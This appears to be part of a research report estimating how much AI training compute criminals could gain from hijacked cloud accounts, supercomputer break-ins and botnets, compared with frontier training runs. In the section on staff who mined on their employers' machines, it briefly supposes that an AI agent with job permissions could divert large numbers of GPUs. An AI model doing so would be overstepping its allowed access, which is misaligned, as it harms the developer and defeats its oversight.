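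The Record's *Ukrainian arrested for infecting US cloud provider with cryptomining malware* gives more of the Ukrainian police's account. They say that, starting in 2021, the man used automatic password-guessing software to get into 1,500 accounts at a subsidiary of one of the world's largest e-commerce companies, then ran mining software on more than a million virtual computers. The authorities didn't name the company. A cloud provider had told Europol about the compromised accounts in January 2023, a year before the arrest.

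SecurityWeek's *Hacker Behind $2 Million Cryptocurrency Mining Scheme Arrested in Ukraine* quotes the police as saying that the suspect "created" a million servers, which makes the million a running total for the whole operation rather than the number running at once. The money also rules out a permanent fleet of that size. A million of AWS's eight-processor machines without GPUs, at about 40 cents an hour each, would have cost $7 billion over two years, while the suspect earned about $2 million, or $2 per server.

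Most of the Ukrainian suspect's million servers must have been short-lived. If they ran for between three hours and two days, like the machines in Pranavahebbar's campaign, and he spread them evenly over two years, he had between 170 and 2,700 running at any one time. Neither Europol nor the Ukrainian police published a GPU count or said whether any of the servers had a GPU.

### A ceiling from the money

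The authorities gave the suspect's earnings but not the cost of the machines he used, which is the figure needed to infer GPU-hours. The security company Sysdig estimated in 2022 that cryptojacking costs victims about $53 for every $1 that the criminals make. Applying that ratio here gives:

$2 million × 53 = $106 million

$106 million ÷ $4 per GPU-hour ≈ 26 million A100-hours

$106 million ÷ $3 per GPU-hour ≈ 35 million A100-hours

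This equals 8 to 11 million H100-hours, more than the ceiling for the second ShadowRay campaign but far less than the 48 million for the first. Supplying that much over two years would take 1,500 to 2,000 A100s running continuously, or roughly one for each hijacked account. Customers who already used GPUs could plausibly have had a quota of one A100, but it is unlikely that all 1,500 accounts belonged to such customers.

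The 53-to-1 ratio comes from one study of one group. Sysdig's researchers traced ten digital wallets belonging to TeamTNT, which had been attacking cloud systems since late 2019 and may have been a single person (Lang, 2022, *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*). The wallets had received about 40 Monero coins, worth some $8,100 at April 2022 prices. The researchers then tested how much it cost to mine Monero on various AWS machines and found a median of about $11,000 per coin. At that rate, 40 coins would cost $440,000. Sysdig reports $430,000, which is about 53 times $8,100.

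So the $430,000 is an estimate of what the mining would have cost on AWS, not a total of the victims' actual bills. Sysdig probably missed some of TeamTNT's wallets, but this doesn't affect the ratio of cost to earnings, because extra coins would raise both in the same proportion. The ratio does depend on the price of Monero. If the price doubled and mining a coin took the same amount of work, the cost per dollar earned would fall to about $27.

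A bigger problem is that the ratio describes mining on ordinary processors. Lang explains that cloud criminals usually choose Monero because most cloud machines have no GPU, and that GPU mining would otherwise pay better. The $106 million calculation is therefore inconsistent, because it estimates the cost of mining without GPUs and then converts all of that money into GPU time. If the suspect mined Monero on ordinary processors, the bill could be about $106 million, but hardly any of it was for A100 time. If he used GPUs, the bill was probably much smaller.

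A fraud case from the same period gives an idea of how much computing the Ukrainian suspect used to mine $2 million. Charles Parks obtained more than $3.5 million of cloud computing between January and August 2021 and used it to mine nearly $1 million in Ether, Litecoin and Monero, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York. Prosecutors said he repeatedly asked one provider for machines with GPUs. He used roughly $3.50 of computing for every $1 he mined. At the same ratio, the Ukrainian suspect's computing would have cost $7 million, enough for 1.8 to 2.3 million A100-hours.

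Parks, however, was mining at a profitable time. Ether was the most important coin for GPU miners until September 2022, when its network stopped using mining. The same GPUs earned much less after that, so each dollar of proceeds took more GPU time. The Ukrainian operation began in 2021 and may have continued well past the change. In its later months, the ratio for GPUs could have been above 53, so $106 million isn't a strict upper limit. A list of the coins the operation mined, and when, would narrow down the total, and police may well have one from the equipment they seized.

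### The hosting company

In June 2025, Ukrainian police announced the arrest of a 35-year-old man from Poltava in a similar case. He had allegedly broken into more than 5,000 customer accounts at an international hosting company and started virtual machines there to mine cryptocurrency, according to Antoniuk in *Ukrainian police arrest hacker who used hosting firm's servers to mine cryptocurrency*. The police put the company's losses at $4.5 million. ITC.ua noted that they didn't disclose how much he had earned.

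Because the $4.5 million is already a cost, Sysdig's ratio isn't needed:

$4.5 million ÷ $4 per GPU-hour ≈ 1.1 million A100-hours

$4.5 million ÷ $3 per GPU-hour = 1.5 million A100-hours

The true number was probably far lower. The company rents out servers for websites and online platforms, which rarely need GPUs, and the police's estimate of its losses may include more than the value of the computing time. The suspect had been attacking companies since at least 2018, but the police didn't say when he began attacking this one. The ceiling is equivalent to 130 to 170 A100s running continuously if he used the machines for a year, or about 20 if he used them for seven years.

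The ceiling for the 2024 case is more than twenty times the ceiling for this one, but nearly all of the difference comes from Sysdig's ratio. With Parks's ratio, the two operations would look similar in size, with costs of $7 million and $4.5 million.

### Frauds that got past the limits

Parks opened his own accounts under various names and didn't pay. This wasn't hijacking, but it shows how much computing power a provider will let a dishonest customer use. He got extra capacity by telling one provider that he was building an online training company that would serve 10,000 students at once.

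Prosecutors also said that Parks launched tens of thousands of GPU machines. Like the million in the Ukrainian case, this total could easily mislead, because it counts every machine launched rather than the number running at once. If he launched 20,000, his $3.5 million bill comes to $175 per machine, enough for 50 hours on a machine with one A100 at $3.50 an hour. Over eight months, an average of about 170 machines would have been running at a time.

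Ho Jun Jia, from Singapore, ran up a larger bill a few years earlier. Singapore Police Force's *Mined Over Matter* (2024) describes how he impersonated a co-founder of Riot Games to obtain $5.4 million of computing from AWS and Google, which he used between November 2017 and March 2018. He persuaded the providers to give him more computing power and let him pay later, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, in *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*. He was briefly one of AWS's largest users by data volume.

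Nvidia's best data-centre GPU at the time was the V100, which has two-fifths of the A100's peak speed and cost about $3 an hour on AWS. If Ho spent everything on V100s, he got 1.8 million GPU-hours, equivalent to about 720,000 A100-hours. He would have had about 500 V100s running for the whole five months. He mined Ether among other coins, so he probably used GPUs, but no published document says which ones.

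Both men got around the quotas by deceiving the provider's staff and kept going for months. Someone who hijacks an account can try this in the owner's name, but the owner may notice the emails or the bill.

| Case | Cost of the computing | A100-hours it could cover | Evidence of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, January 2024, using Sysdig's ratio | $106 million (inferred) | 26–35 million | None published |
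| Ukraine, January 2024, using Parks's ratio | $7 million (inferred) | 1.8–2.3 million | None published |
| Ukraine, June 2025 | $4.5 million (police estimate) | 1.1–1.5 million | None published |
| Parks, 2021 | $3.5 million | 0.9–1.2 million | Prosecutors said he requested and launched GPU machines |
| Ho, 2017–2018 | $5.4 million | 0.7 million (converted from V100s) | Indirect: he mined Ether |
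| Microsoft's customers, 2023 report | $300,000 | 75,000–100,000 | Microsoft names the GPU models that thieves used most |

### How often do thieves get data-centre GPUs?

Microsoft's 2023 report is the best evidence that thieves get data-centre GPUs through hijacked cloud accounts. It lists Nvidia's T4, V100 and A100 as the chips that criminals abused most. The T4 has about a fifth of the A100's peak speed, so a stolen fleet that mixed the three would do much less training than the same number of A100s. Microsoft didn't publish the number of chips or say how often thieves got each kind.

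AWS gave more detail about a campaign that began on 2 November 2025, but its numbers are for machines the thieves requested, not machines they obtained. *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* reports that the thieves first checked an account's quotas and were mining within ten minutes of getting in. They created 14 "auto scaling groups", sets of identical machines that AWS enlarges or shrinks automatically, and set each to start with 20 machines and grow to as many as 999. Some groups were for GPU machines, including the type with eight A100s, and others were for machines without GPUs.

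If all 14 groups had consisted of eight-A100 machines and reached their maximum size, the thieves would have had almost 112,000 A100s. At the starting size, they would have had 2,240. But the maximum of 999 machines per group was only a setting, and AWS doesn't say how many machines actually started. The thieves ran into the account's quotas, and they were also mining on ordinary processors in the same account. Their mining software was downloaded more than 100,000 times, but that count can't be used to estimate the number of machines, since one machine can download the same program many times.

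The GPU groups used "spot" machines, spare capacity that AWS rents out at a discount and can take back at short notice. If the two Ukrainian suspects also used discounted machines, at half the assumed $3 to $4 an hour, the ceilings for their cases would double.

The only exact count of stolen computing power comes from an attack on a single AWS account on 28 November 2025. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, report that the intruder tried five times to start a machine with eight H100s, and that every attempt failed because AWS had none available. The intruder then started a machine with eight A100s, at $32.77 an hour, and shut it down after five minutes. That comes to about two-thirds of an A100-hour, worth $2.73. Even an undetected thief with enough quota may therefore be unable to get the best GPUs, because paying customers are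 already using them.

This intruder may have wanted the GPUs for AI training, which almost no other known thief has. Brucato and Clark found a script that was meant to install training software and start training a model with 12 billion parameters, but it relied on code from an online repository that doesn't exist. They suspect that an AI model wrote the script, and they think the intruder may have planned to resell access to the machine rather than train a model. Training a 12-billion-parameter model from scratch on 240 billion tokens, a modest amount for that size, would take about 38,000 A100-hours, or about 200 days on eight A100s, and cost close to $160,000.

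Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) has chapters on software flaws, stolen identities and data theft, but none on stolen computing power. Some criminals look for GPUs outside the cloud. In 2026, Microsoft described a campaign that infected individual devices to mine cryptocurrency on their graphics cards.

Thieves evidently get into accounts with data-centre GPUs often enough for Microsoft to rank the models they use most, but the largest number that any of these reports documents a thief controlling is eight. The true maximum is almost certainly higher, because Parks alone probably had more than a hundred GPUs at a time, and security companies are most likely to write up attacks they caught early. Cloud providers could settle the question by publishing totals from their billing records.

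## Do supercomputer break-ins and very large botnets add much AI computing power?

Some thefts of computing power look far bigger than the hijacking of one cloud machine with eight A100s, but little or none of the hardware was GPUs, so its value for AI depends on how much training other kinds of chip can do. In early 2018, a single operator remotely controlled a mining botnet of more than half a million hijacked machines. In May 2020, intruders broke into supercomputers across Europe. In November 2026, attackers reportedly redirected about 64,000 Bitcoin miners.

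### How many processors equal one A100?

A CPU, the general-purpose processor in every computer, contains a number of cores that each work through their own instructions. Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation’s Supercomputers*, gives a node with two 24-core Intel processors as an example of supercomputer hardware in 2020. He led the University of Bath's response to that year's break-ins. Each core in a processor of that kind can do up to 64 operations per clock cycle on 32-bit numbers, at about 2 billion cycles per second under heavy load:

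24 cores × 64 operations × 2 billion cycles ≈ 3 × 10^12 FLOP per second

The A100's peak is 312 × 10^12 operations per second, about a hundred times higher, so matching one A100 takes about 100 of these processors, or 50 nodes, or 2,400 cores. A small cloud machine with eight virtual processors usually runs on four physical cores, so it would take about 600 of those machines.

The gap is narrower for some newer hardware. Since 2023, Intel's server processors have included matrix units that do up to 16 times as many operations per cycle in BFLOAT16. On paper, six or seven 24-core processors with these units match an A100. In practice they would fall short, because their memory supplies data about a fifth as fast as an A100's.

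### The 2020 supercomputer break-ins

The first public report came on 11 May 2020, when the University of Edinburgh shut down ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer. ZDNet's *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency* lists the incidents that other centres announced over the next few days:

- five clusters in the German state of Baden-Württemberg: Hawk in Stuttgart, bwUniCluster 2.0 and ForHLR II in Karlsruhe, JUSTUS in Ulm and BinAC in Tübingen
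- JURECA, JUDAC and JUWELS at the Jülich research centre
- Taurus in Dresden
- a cluster at the Leibniz computing centre near Munich, and another at a Munich university's physics faculty
- the Swiss national supercomputing centre, which closed outside access to its systems

Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* adds NEMO in Freiburg, and Davenport adds Balena at the University of Bath. A blogger also named a system in Barcelona.

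Many of the systems that were shut down may never have mined anything, since a shutdown is evidence only that the operator found or feared an intruder. EGI (2020), a federation that provides computing for European researchers, said that mining malware had affected the targeted systems "in some instances". According to Infosecurity Magazine, EGI's security team analysed two incidents and blamed both on someone who wanted to mine with CPUs. Cado Security examined malware samples from the break-ins and found that the attackers had installed a miner for Monero, a coin suited to mining on CPUs.

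The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020) reports that Edinburgh denied the ARCHER incident involved mining. Davenport and others doubted the mining explanation altogether and thought the mining might be camouflage. SiliconANGLE (2020) reports that most of the targeted systems were doing COVID-19 research, which a spy might want to read. If the mining was a cover story, the attackers had little reason to use much computing power.

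These accounts include no reports of the attackers using GPUs, and ARCHER didn't have any. The attackers may not have used many CPUs either. Edinburgh reported the intrusion on ARCHER's login nodes, the few machines where researchers sign in and prepare their work. The thousands of other nodes normally take jobs from a scheduler, a program that queues them and records who ran what. A miner that stayed on a login node would have had a few dozen of ARCHER's 120,000 cores.

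How long the mining lasted is just as uncertain. In two of the incidents, the attackers set their miner to run only at night, according to SiliconANGLE. Bath treated Balena as under attack from 3 to 15 May. Davenport's team found signs on Balena that the intruders had been preparing something, but he doesn't report any mining.

A ceiling is still possible. By Davenport's core counts, ARCHER and JUWELS would each match about 50 A100s, and Balena's 3,000 cores would match about one. The largest system on his list that was running at the time, SuperMUC near Munich, had 300,000 cores, worth about 125 A100s. If the attackers had fully used a dozen machines of SuperMUC's size, day and night for 13 days, they would have got:

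12 × 125 A100s × 312 hours ≈ 470,000 A100-hours

The main GPU system the attackers might have reached was Piz Daint, at the Swiss centre. It had about 5,700 P100s, an older Nvidia chip with 6% of the A100's peak speed. Together they would match about 340 A100s and add 110,000 A100-hours over the same 13 days. JUWELS also had a couple of hundred V100s, which would barely change the total. The upper limit for the whole episode is therefore about 580,000 A100-hours, or 180,000 H100-hours, which is close to the central estimate for the second ShadowRay campaign. The true figure may have been a few hundred A100-hours or less.

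A similar break-in could yield far more today. Jülich added more than 3,700 A100s to JUWELS later in 2020, and its newest supercomputer, JUPITER, has about 24,000 Nvidia GPUs of the H100's generation. All of JUPITER would supply roughly 580,000 H100-hours a day, three times the 2020 ceiling. However, a thief would struggle to keep even a tenth of such a machine for long. Researchers queue for time on it, so they would notice the missing capacity, and the scheduler's records would show which account was using it. Centres also limit how long a job can run. Balena, for example, limits jobs to one week.

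### PoeLLM and the servers that run AI tools

PoeLLM is malware that has hijacked more than 3,400 servers since April 2026. Black Lotus Labs, the research team at network company Lumen, described it in October. The name comes from a poem that the attacker posted on the code-hosting site GitHub, in which four words stand for the address of the server that controls the botnet. In *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet*, Kapko (2026) quotes Lumen engineer Ryan English calling the botnet "a private army of AI-enabled proxies".

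Most of the software the attacker targeted doesn't need GPUs, so the botnet may be less of a GPU fleet than that description suggests. *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most victims appeared to be running AI tools such as LiteLLM and Ollama, and that hundreds ran Gotenberg, which converts documents to PDF, or Gitea, which stores program code. LiteLLM passes requests to AI models that usually run on someone else's machines, so its server can be small and cheap. Ollama runs models on the owner's hardware and works much better with a GPU, but doesn't require one. Black Lotus Labs didn't publish how many victims ran each tool or how many had GPUs.

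There is good evidence that the attacker controlled many of the servers. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* reports that the main thing the first 900 victims had in common was contact with Kryptex, a Russian mining service. The malware installed two miners, Iron and XMRig. XMRig is best known for mining Monero on CPUs but can also use GPUs. The attacker also used hijacked servers to scan for and attack new victims, which needs little computing power.

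If each of the 3,400 servers had one 24-core processor and no GPU, the whole botnet would match 34 A100s. If all the processors had Intel's matrix units, it would match about 540 in theory. A fairer guess might be that one server in ten had a GPU, and that those GPUs were on average half as fast as an A100. The botnet would then match 170 A100s at full size. The attacker began scanning widely in May, so if the botnet grew steadily from then until the end of September, it would average 85 A100s over about 3,700 hours, or some 310,000 A100-hours. Only the number of servers and the dates come from Black Lotus Labs.

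A much more generous estimate assumes that every server had one A100 and that the attacker held them all from 13 April, when the poem first appeared, until early October. That comes to about 14 million A100-hours, or 4.5 million H100-hours. The published evidence doesn't rule out eight A100s per server, but at the AWS price of $32.77 an hour each, those servers would rent for nearly $1 billion a year. It is very unlikely that the owners of such expensive hardware mostly ran it behind unpatched free software.

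English also warned that the attacker could abuse the AI models on hijacked servers and steal access credentials. A stolen key for a commercial model lets a thief query the model at the victim's expense, but the provider still controls the chips, so the thief can't use them to train a different model.

### Half a million ordinary computers

Smominru, which the security company Proofpoint described in January 2018, was one of the largest mining botnets by number of machines. Proofpoint counted more than 526,000 infected Windows machines and believed most were servers. They had mined about 8,900 Monero coins since May 2017, worth around $3 million at the time.

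A typical four-core machine of that period could do roughly 0.4 × 10^12 FLOP per second at peak, so about 800 of them would match one A100, and the botnet would match about 650 A100s. If its operator had run every machine at full speed for the eight months, the total would have been about 3.8 million A100-hours, or 1.2 million H100-hours.

Smominru's earnings suggest that its real output was much smaller. Proofpoint estimated that it was earning about $8,500 a day, or 1.6 cents per machine. That is a small fraction of what one desktop processor could have earned by mining Monero around the clock in early 2018. Many of the machines were probably switched off, busy with other work or too old to mine well, and others may have been cleaned up and infected again.

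Monero's total mining speed gives a rough check on the combined computing power of all botnets of this kind. In 2025, Monero miners worldwide made about 5 billion guesses per second. A 24-core server processor makes about 10,000, so half a million such processors could have done all the mining, both honest and criminal. They would train AI about as fast as 5,000 A100s. A study from early 2018, mentioned by The Block, concluded that malicious mining had produced more than 4% of all Monero in circulation. If criminals had a similar share of mining in 2025, their processors would match about 200 A100s.

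Intel's newer matrix units could raise that figure several times over. The check also leaves out any unused GPUs in machines mining Monero on their CPUs, though a thief would control those too. Still, an extra hundred thousand ordinary machines would add only as much training speed as 125 A100s, even if they worked together as well as the chips in one data centre.

### The Bitcoin miners at Luxor

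The November 2026 hijack at Luxor, which sells software and services to Bitcoin mining companies, reportedly affected about 64,000 machines, more than almost any GPU fleet in the world. Luxor (2026) says it manages over a gigawatt of Bitcoin mining and data-centre computing. Its April announcement of Commander, a program for running large mining operations, describes a "single control layer" that can send commands to many machines at once across a customer's whole fleet. A thief who controlled a system like that could redirect the rewards from thousands of machines without breaking into each one, while the machines carried on with the same calculation.

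Bitcoin miners add no AI computing power. Their chips can only compute SHA-256, a hash function that turns any input into a 256-bit number. The steps of SHA-256 are built into the circuits, which makes a miner far faster at hashing than a GPU but also makes it impossible to reprogram for anything else. Training an AI model requires multiplying large tables of fractional numbers and storing billions of adjustable values between steps, and a mining chip has neither the multipliers nor the memory for that.

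The theft was huge by other measures. A recent Bitcoin miner uses about 3.5 kilowatts, so 64,000 of them would draw about 220 megawatts, enough to run about 160,000 H100s with their servers and cooling. Each miner makes about 200 trillion guesses per second, and each guess takes a few thousand simple integer operations. Together, the 64,000 machines would do about 5 × 10^22 of these operations per second and pass 10^26 in about half an hour. California's 10^26 threshold covers both integer and floating-point operations, but only those that a developer uses to train a model.

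The owner of a GPU, by contrast, can switch it from mining to AI training by loading other software. A report of "64,000 hijacked miners" could therefore describe a very large AI resource or none at all, depending on which coin they mine. Bitcoin mining moved from GPUs to specialised chips in about 2013, so a theft of Bitcoin miners today can be counted as adding no AI computing power.

### Staff who mined on their employers' machines

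Before 2020, the people who mined cryptocurrency on supercomputers were usually employees. In February 2018, Russian authorities arrested engineers at a nuclear research centre for mining on its supercomputer, according to *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency*. A month later, Australian officials began investigating a similar case at the national weather bureau. The article doesn't say how long the mining lasted in either case or whether it used GPUs.

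Cases like these should be counted separately from hijacked fleets because the people responsible already had access. That access can make the diversion harder to notice, because an employee who is allowed to run large jobs can disguise mining as work. At an AI developer, an employee or an AI agent with permission to run jobs could in principle divert more GPUs than any outside attacker described so far is known to have controlled.

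## How much compute do frontier models take today?

The largest publicly known training run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly what 160,000 H100s can do in ninety days. A competitive model can take much less. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the models it had released that year took under 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. A hijacked fleet far too small for the largest run could therefore still come closer to what a very good model needs. Both figures are uncertain because most leading developers keep their totals secret.

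### How outsiders estimate a secret total

The formula based on parameters and tokens gives a good estimate if a developer publishes both numbers. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. Epoch AI grades this estimate "high-precision".

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rarely publish these details for their best models, so Epoch AI often has to start from the hardware. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI assumed a run of 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. The cluster size came partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. At 40% utilisation, the two ends of the range are:

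40,000 H100s × 2,160 hours × 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per hour ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

100,000 H100s × 3,960 hours × 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per hour ≈ 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP

That is almost a factor of five, before allowing for any doubt about utilisation.

Sometimes the best evidence of a model's training compute is a statement about its cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI inferred that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

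When even that is missing, Epoch AI works backwards from test scores. It takes models whose training compute it knows, fits a curve relating compute to the score on each benchmark, and reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. Its final estimate is the median across all the benchmarks. Epoch AI tested the method by hiding each known total in turn and estimating it, and was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

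This method also overestimates the compute of any developer that trains unusually efficiently, because it assumes that the unknown model needed as much compute as other models with similar scores. To limit this error, Epoch AI compared the unknown models only with fairly efficient ones. It didn't apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, because progress since the comparison models came out would have made the estimate too high.

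### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 (March 2023) took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the hardware and the length of the run. Its mid-2025 list of large models gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, but evidence about the training cluster suggests a total two to nine times higher. The higher range is probably more accurate, because Epoch AI says it knows more about the cluster and the dates than about the FLOP.

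Each GPT model used far more compute than the last until GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in how OpenAI trained it. Developers first "pretrain" a model to predict text, then "post-train" it, increasingly with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts at tasks. Until recently, pretraining most language models took about a hundred times more compute than post-training them. New post-training techniques then let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining.

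Epoch AI gives no total for GPT-5 in that article. If the saving was at most tenfold, GPT-5's training run used between a tenth of GPT-4.5's compute and nearly all of it. Based on the middle of the cluster-based range for GPT-4.5, GPT-5 would have taken about 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that continuing the earlier pattern would have taken 10^27 FLOP.

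The estimate for Grok 4 looks more solid, but it is also uncertain. Epoch AI puts the cost at $490 million, using rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour. That pays for about 240 million H100-hours, which would yield 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Reaching the estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take nearly 60% utilisation, or some training in 8-bit precision. Epoch AI had already put Grok 3, from February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the difference between the two models is well within the margin of error.

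In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Vladimir Nesov made one of the few public guesses about a 2026 model in a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread. He uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a working figure for Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June. He also guesses 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, three times Grok 4's total, for a model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January 2027.

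| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | H100-hours at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Hardware and time | 15 million |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, "high-precision" | 320 million |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1.2–5.7 × 10^26 (earlier list: 6.4 × 10^25) | Hardware and time | 86–400 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI | 350 million |
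| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.3–3 × 10^26 | Inferred from GPT-4.5 | 20–200 million |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 3 × 10^26 | Nesov's guess | 210 million |

### Anthropic's disclosure

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them considerably less, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, made the same point in a post that day.

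The statement covers only released models. Kaplan's charts also include three internal models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article. The November model is well ahead of anything Anthropic has released, and training it may have taken far more than 10^26 FLOP.

"Most" also allows for exceptions among the released models. Nesov thinks that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most powerful lines, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did. He thinks the models below that threshold are likely earlier versions of Opus. He had previously estimated that the Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit training, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, he halved the number of H100s and guessed that Anthropic had trained in 16 bits.

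backslashN reports that Anthropic clarified on Twitter that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. This rules out the easiest explanation for why the figure is lower than public estimates, which is that Anthropic left out a large final stage of training.

In September 2025, Epoch AI noted that most of the best models since GPT-4 had used less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute. The largest runs had been growing about fivefold a year, but they didn't always produce the best models. Anthropic added evidence that frontier models were still possible below 10^26 FLOP more than a year later, when Epoch AI had expected the top models to return to larger runs.

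The disclosure is harder to compare with Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, or about 10 in its more cautious scenario. The projection covers every developer and counts models built on the same pretraining run only once, so it could be right even if most Claude models fall below that threshold.

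### The argument over compute as a measure

Kaplan attributes the low totals to better training methods and argues that total compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. He says a developer could stay at the frontier with no run above 10^26 FLOP, even without deliberately slowing its research. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need so much of it to find those methods.

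Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers set common limits based on pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR calls loss a better measure than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

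Kaplan objects that loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and GPT-4.5 scored 137. Compute also seems to rank the two models wrongly. Epoch AI lists o3 among models that used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while GPT-4.5 probably used a good deal more. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that Anthropic tested the two companies' models in different configurations, though that matters less when comparing two OpenAI models.

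On LessWrong, commenters worried mainly about hidden computing power. Several proposals for an international agreement on AI rely on monitoring every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If a frontier model takes less compute than those proposals assume, backslashN argues, clusters too small for anyone to monitor could become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier and that a pause in AI development couldn't last as long.

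Nesov was less alarmed, reasoning that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the methods discovered since then are three times as efficient, training an equivalent model would still take 10^26 FLOP. A group with stolen GPUs would also need to know those methods, which Anthropic hasn't published.

In June, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposed that the US government regulate developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a tenth of California's threshold. The rules would apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would almost certainly not cover criminals who trained such a model on hijacked machines. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more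 sense.

Another Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), summarises McCandlish's reasons for linking the disclosure to the proposal. He argues that a rule based only on 10^26 FLOPs can miss capable models, and that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently.

### The data centres behind the runs

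Developers' training sites are now very large compared with the training runs themselves. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. xAI's first large data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, has about 300,000. Its successor, Colossus 2, was due to reach about 1.4 million.

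In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* named Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data centre. If Colossus 2 had reached its target of roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents by then, its size would fit the trend in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, where the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the record would grow from Rainier's 500,000 to about 1.5 million in eleven months. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, or around 100,000 H100-equivalents if Colossus 2 has reached its target.

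Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many runs of GPT-4's size the largest site of December 2025 could complete in a month. Using 16-bit training and taking the number as 20, the site's useful speed was:

20 × 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ 2.6 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP per second

That is the useful output of about 400,000 H100s. Training in 8 bits would roughly double it to 3 × 10^20 FLOP per second, so the time needed for 10^25 FLOP would be:

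10^25 FLOP ÷ (3 × 10^20 FLOP per second) ≈ 33,000 seconds, or about nine hours

At the same speed, 10^26 FLOP would take just under four days, and Grok 4's total would take about nineteen days. Colossus 2, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, could do 10^25 FLOP in about five hours at 16-bit precision, or in half that time at 8-bit.

These times show how much work a site can do, but no developer would train one model in nine hours this way. Lee's calculation is for many runs at once. Training is a long sequence of steps, each of which depends on the one before, so beyond a certain point adding chips to one run saves little time. A developer also needs much of the site to serve customers and do research.

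OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents across all its sites at the end of 2025, and Anthropic probably had more than a million. The world's AI companies had bought about 20 million in total, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running.

### The experiments before the final run

The totals so far cover only the training runs that produced released models. Before such a run, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of these activities at three companies.

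| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

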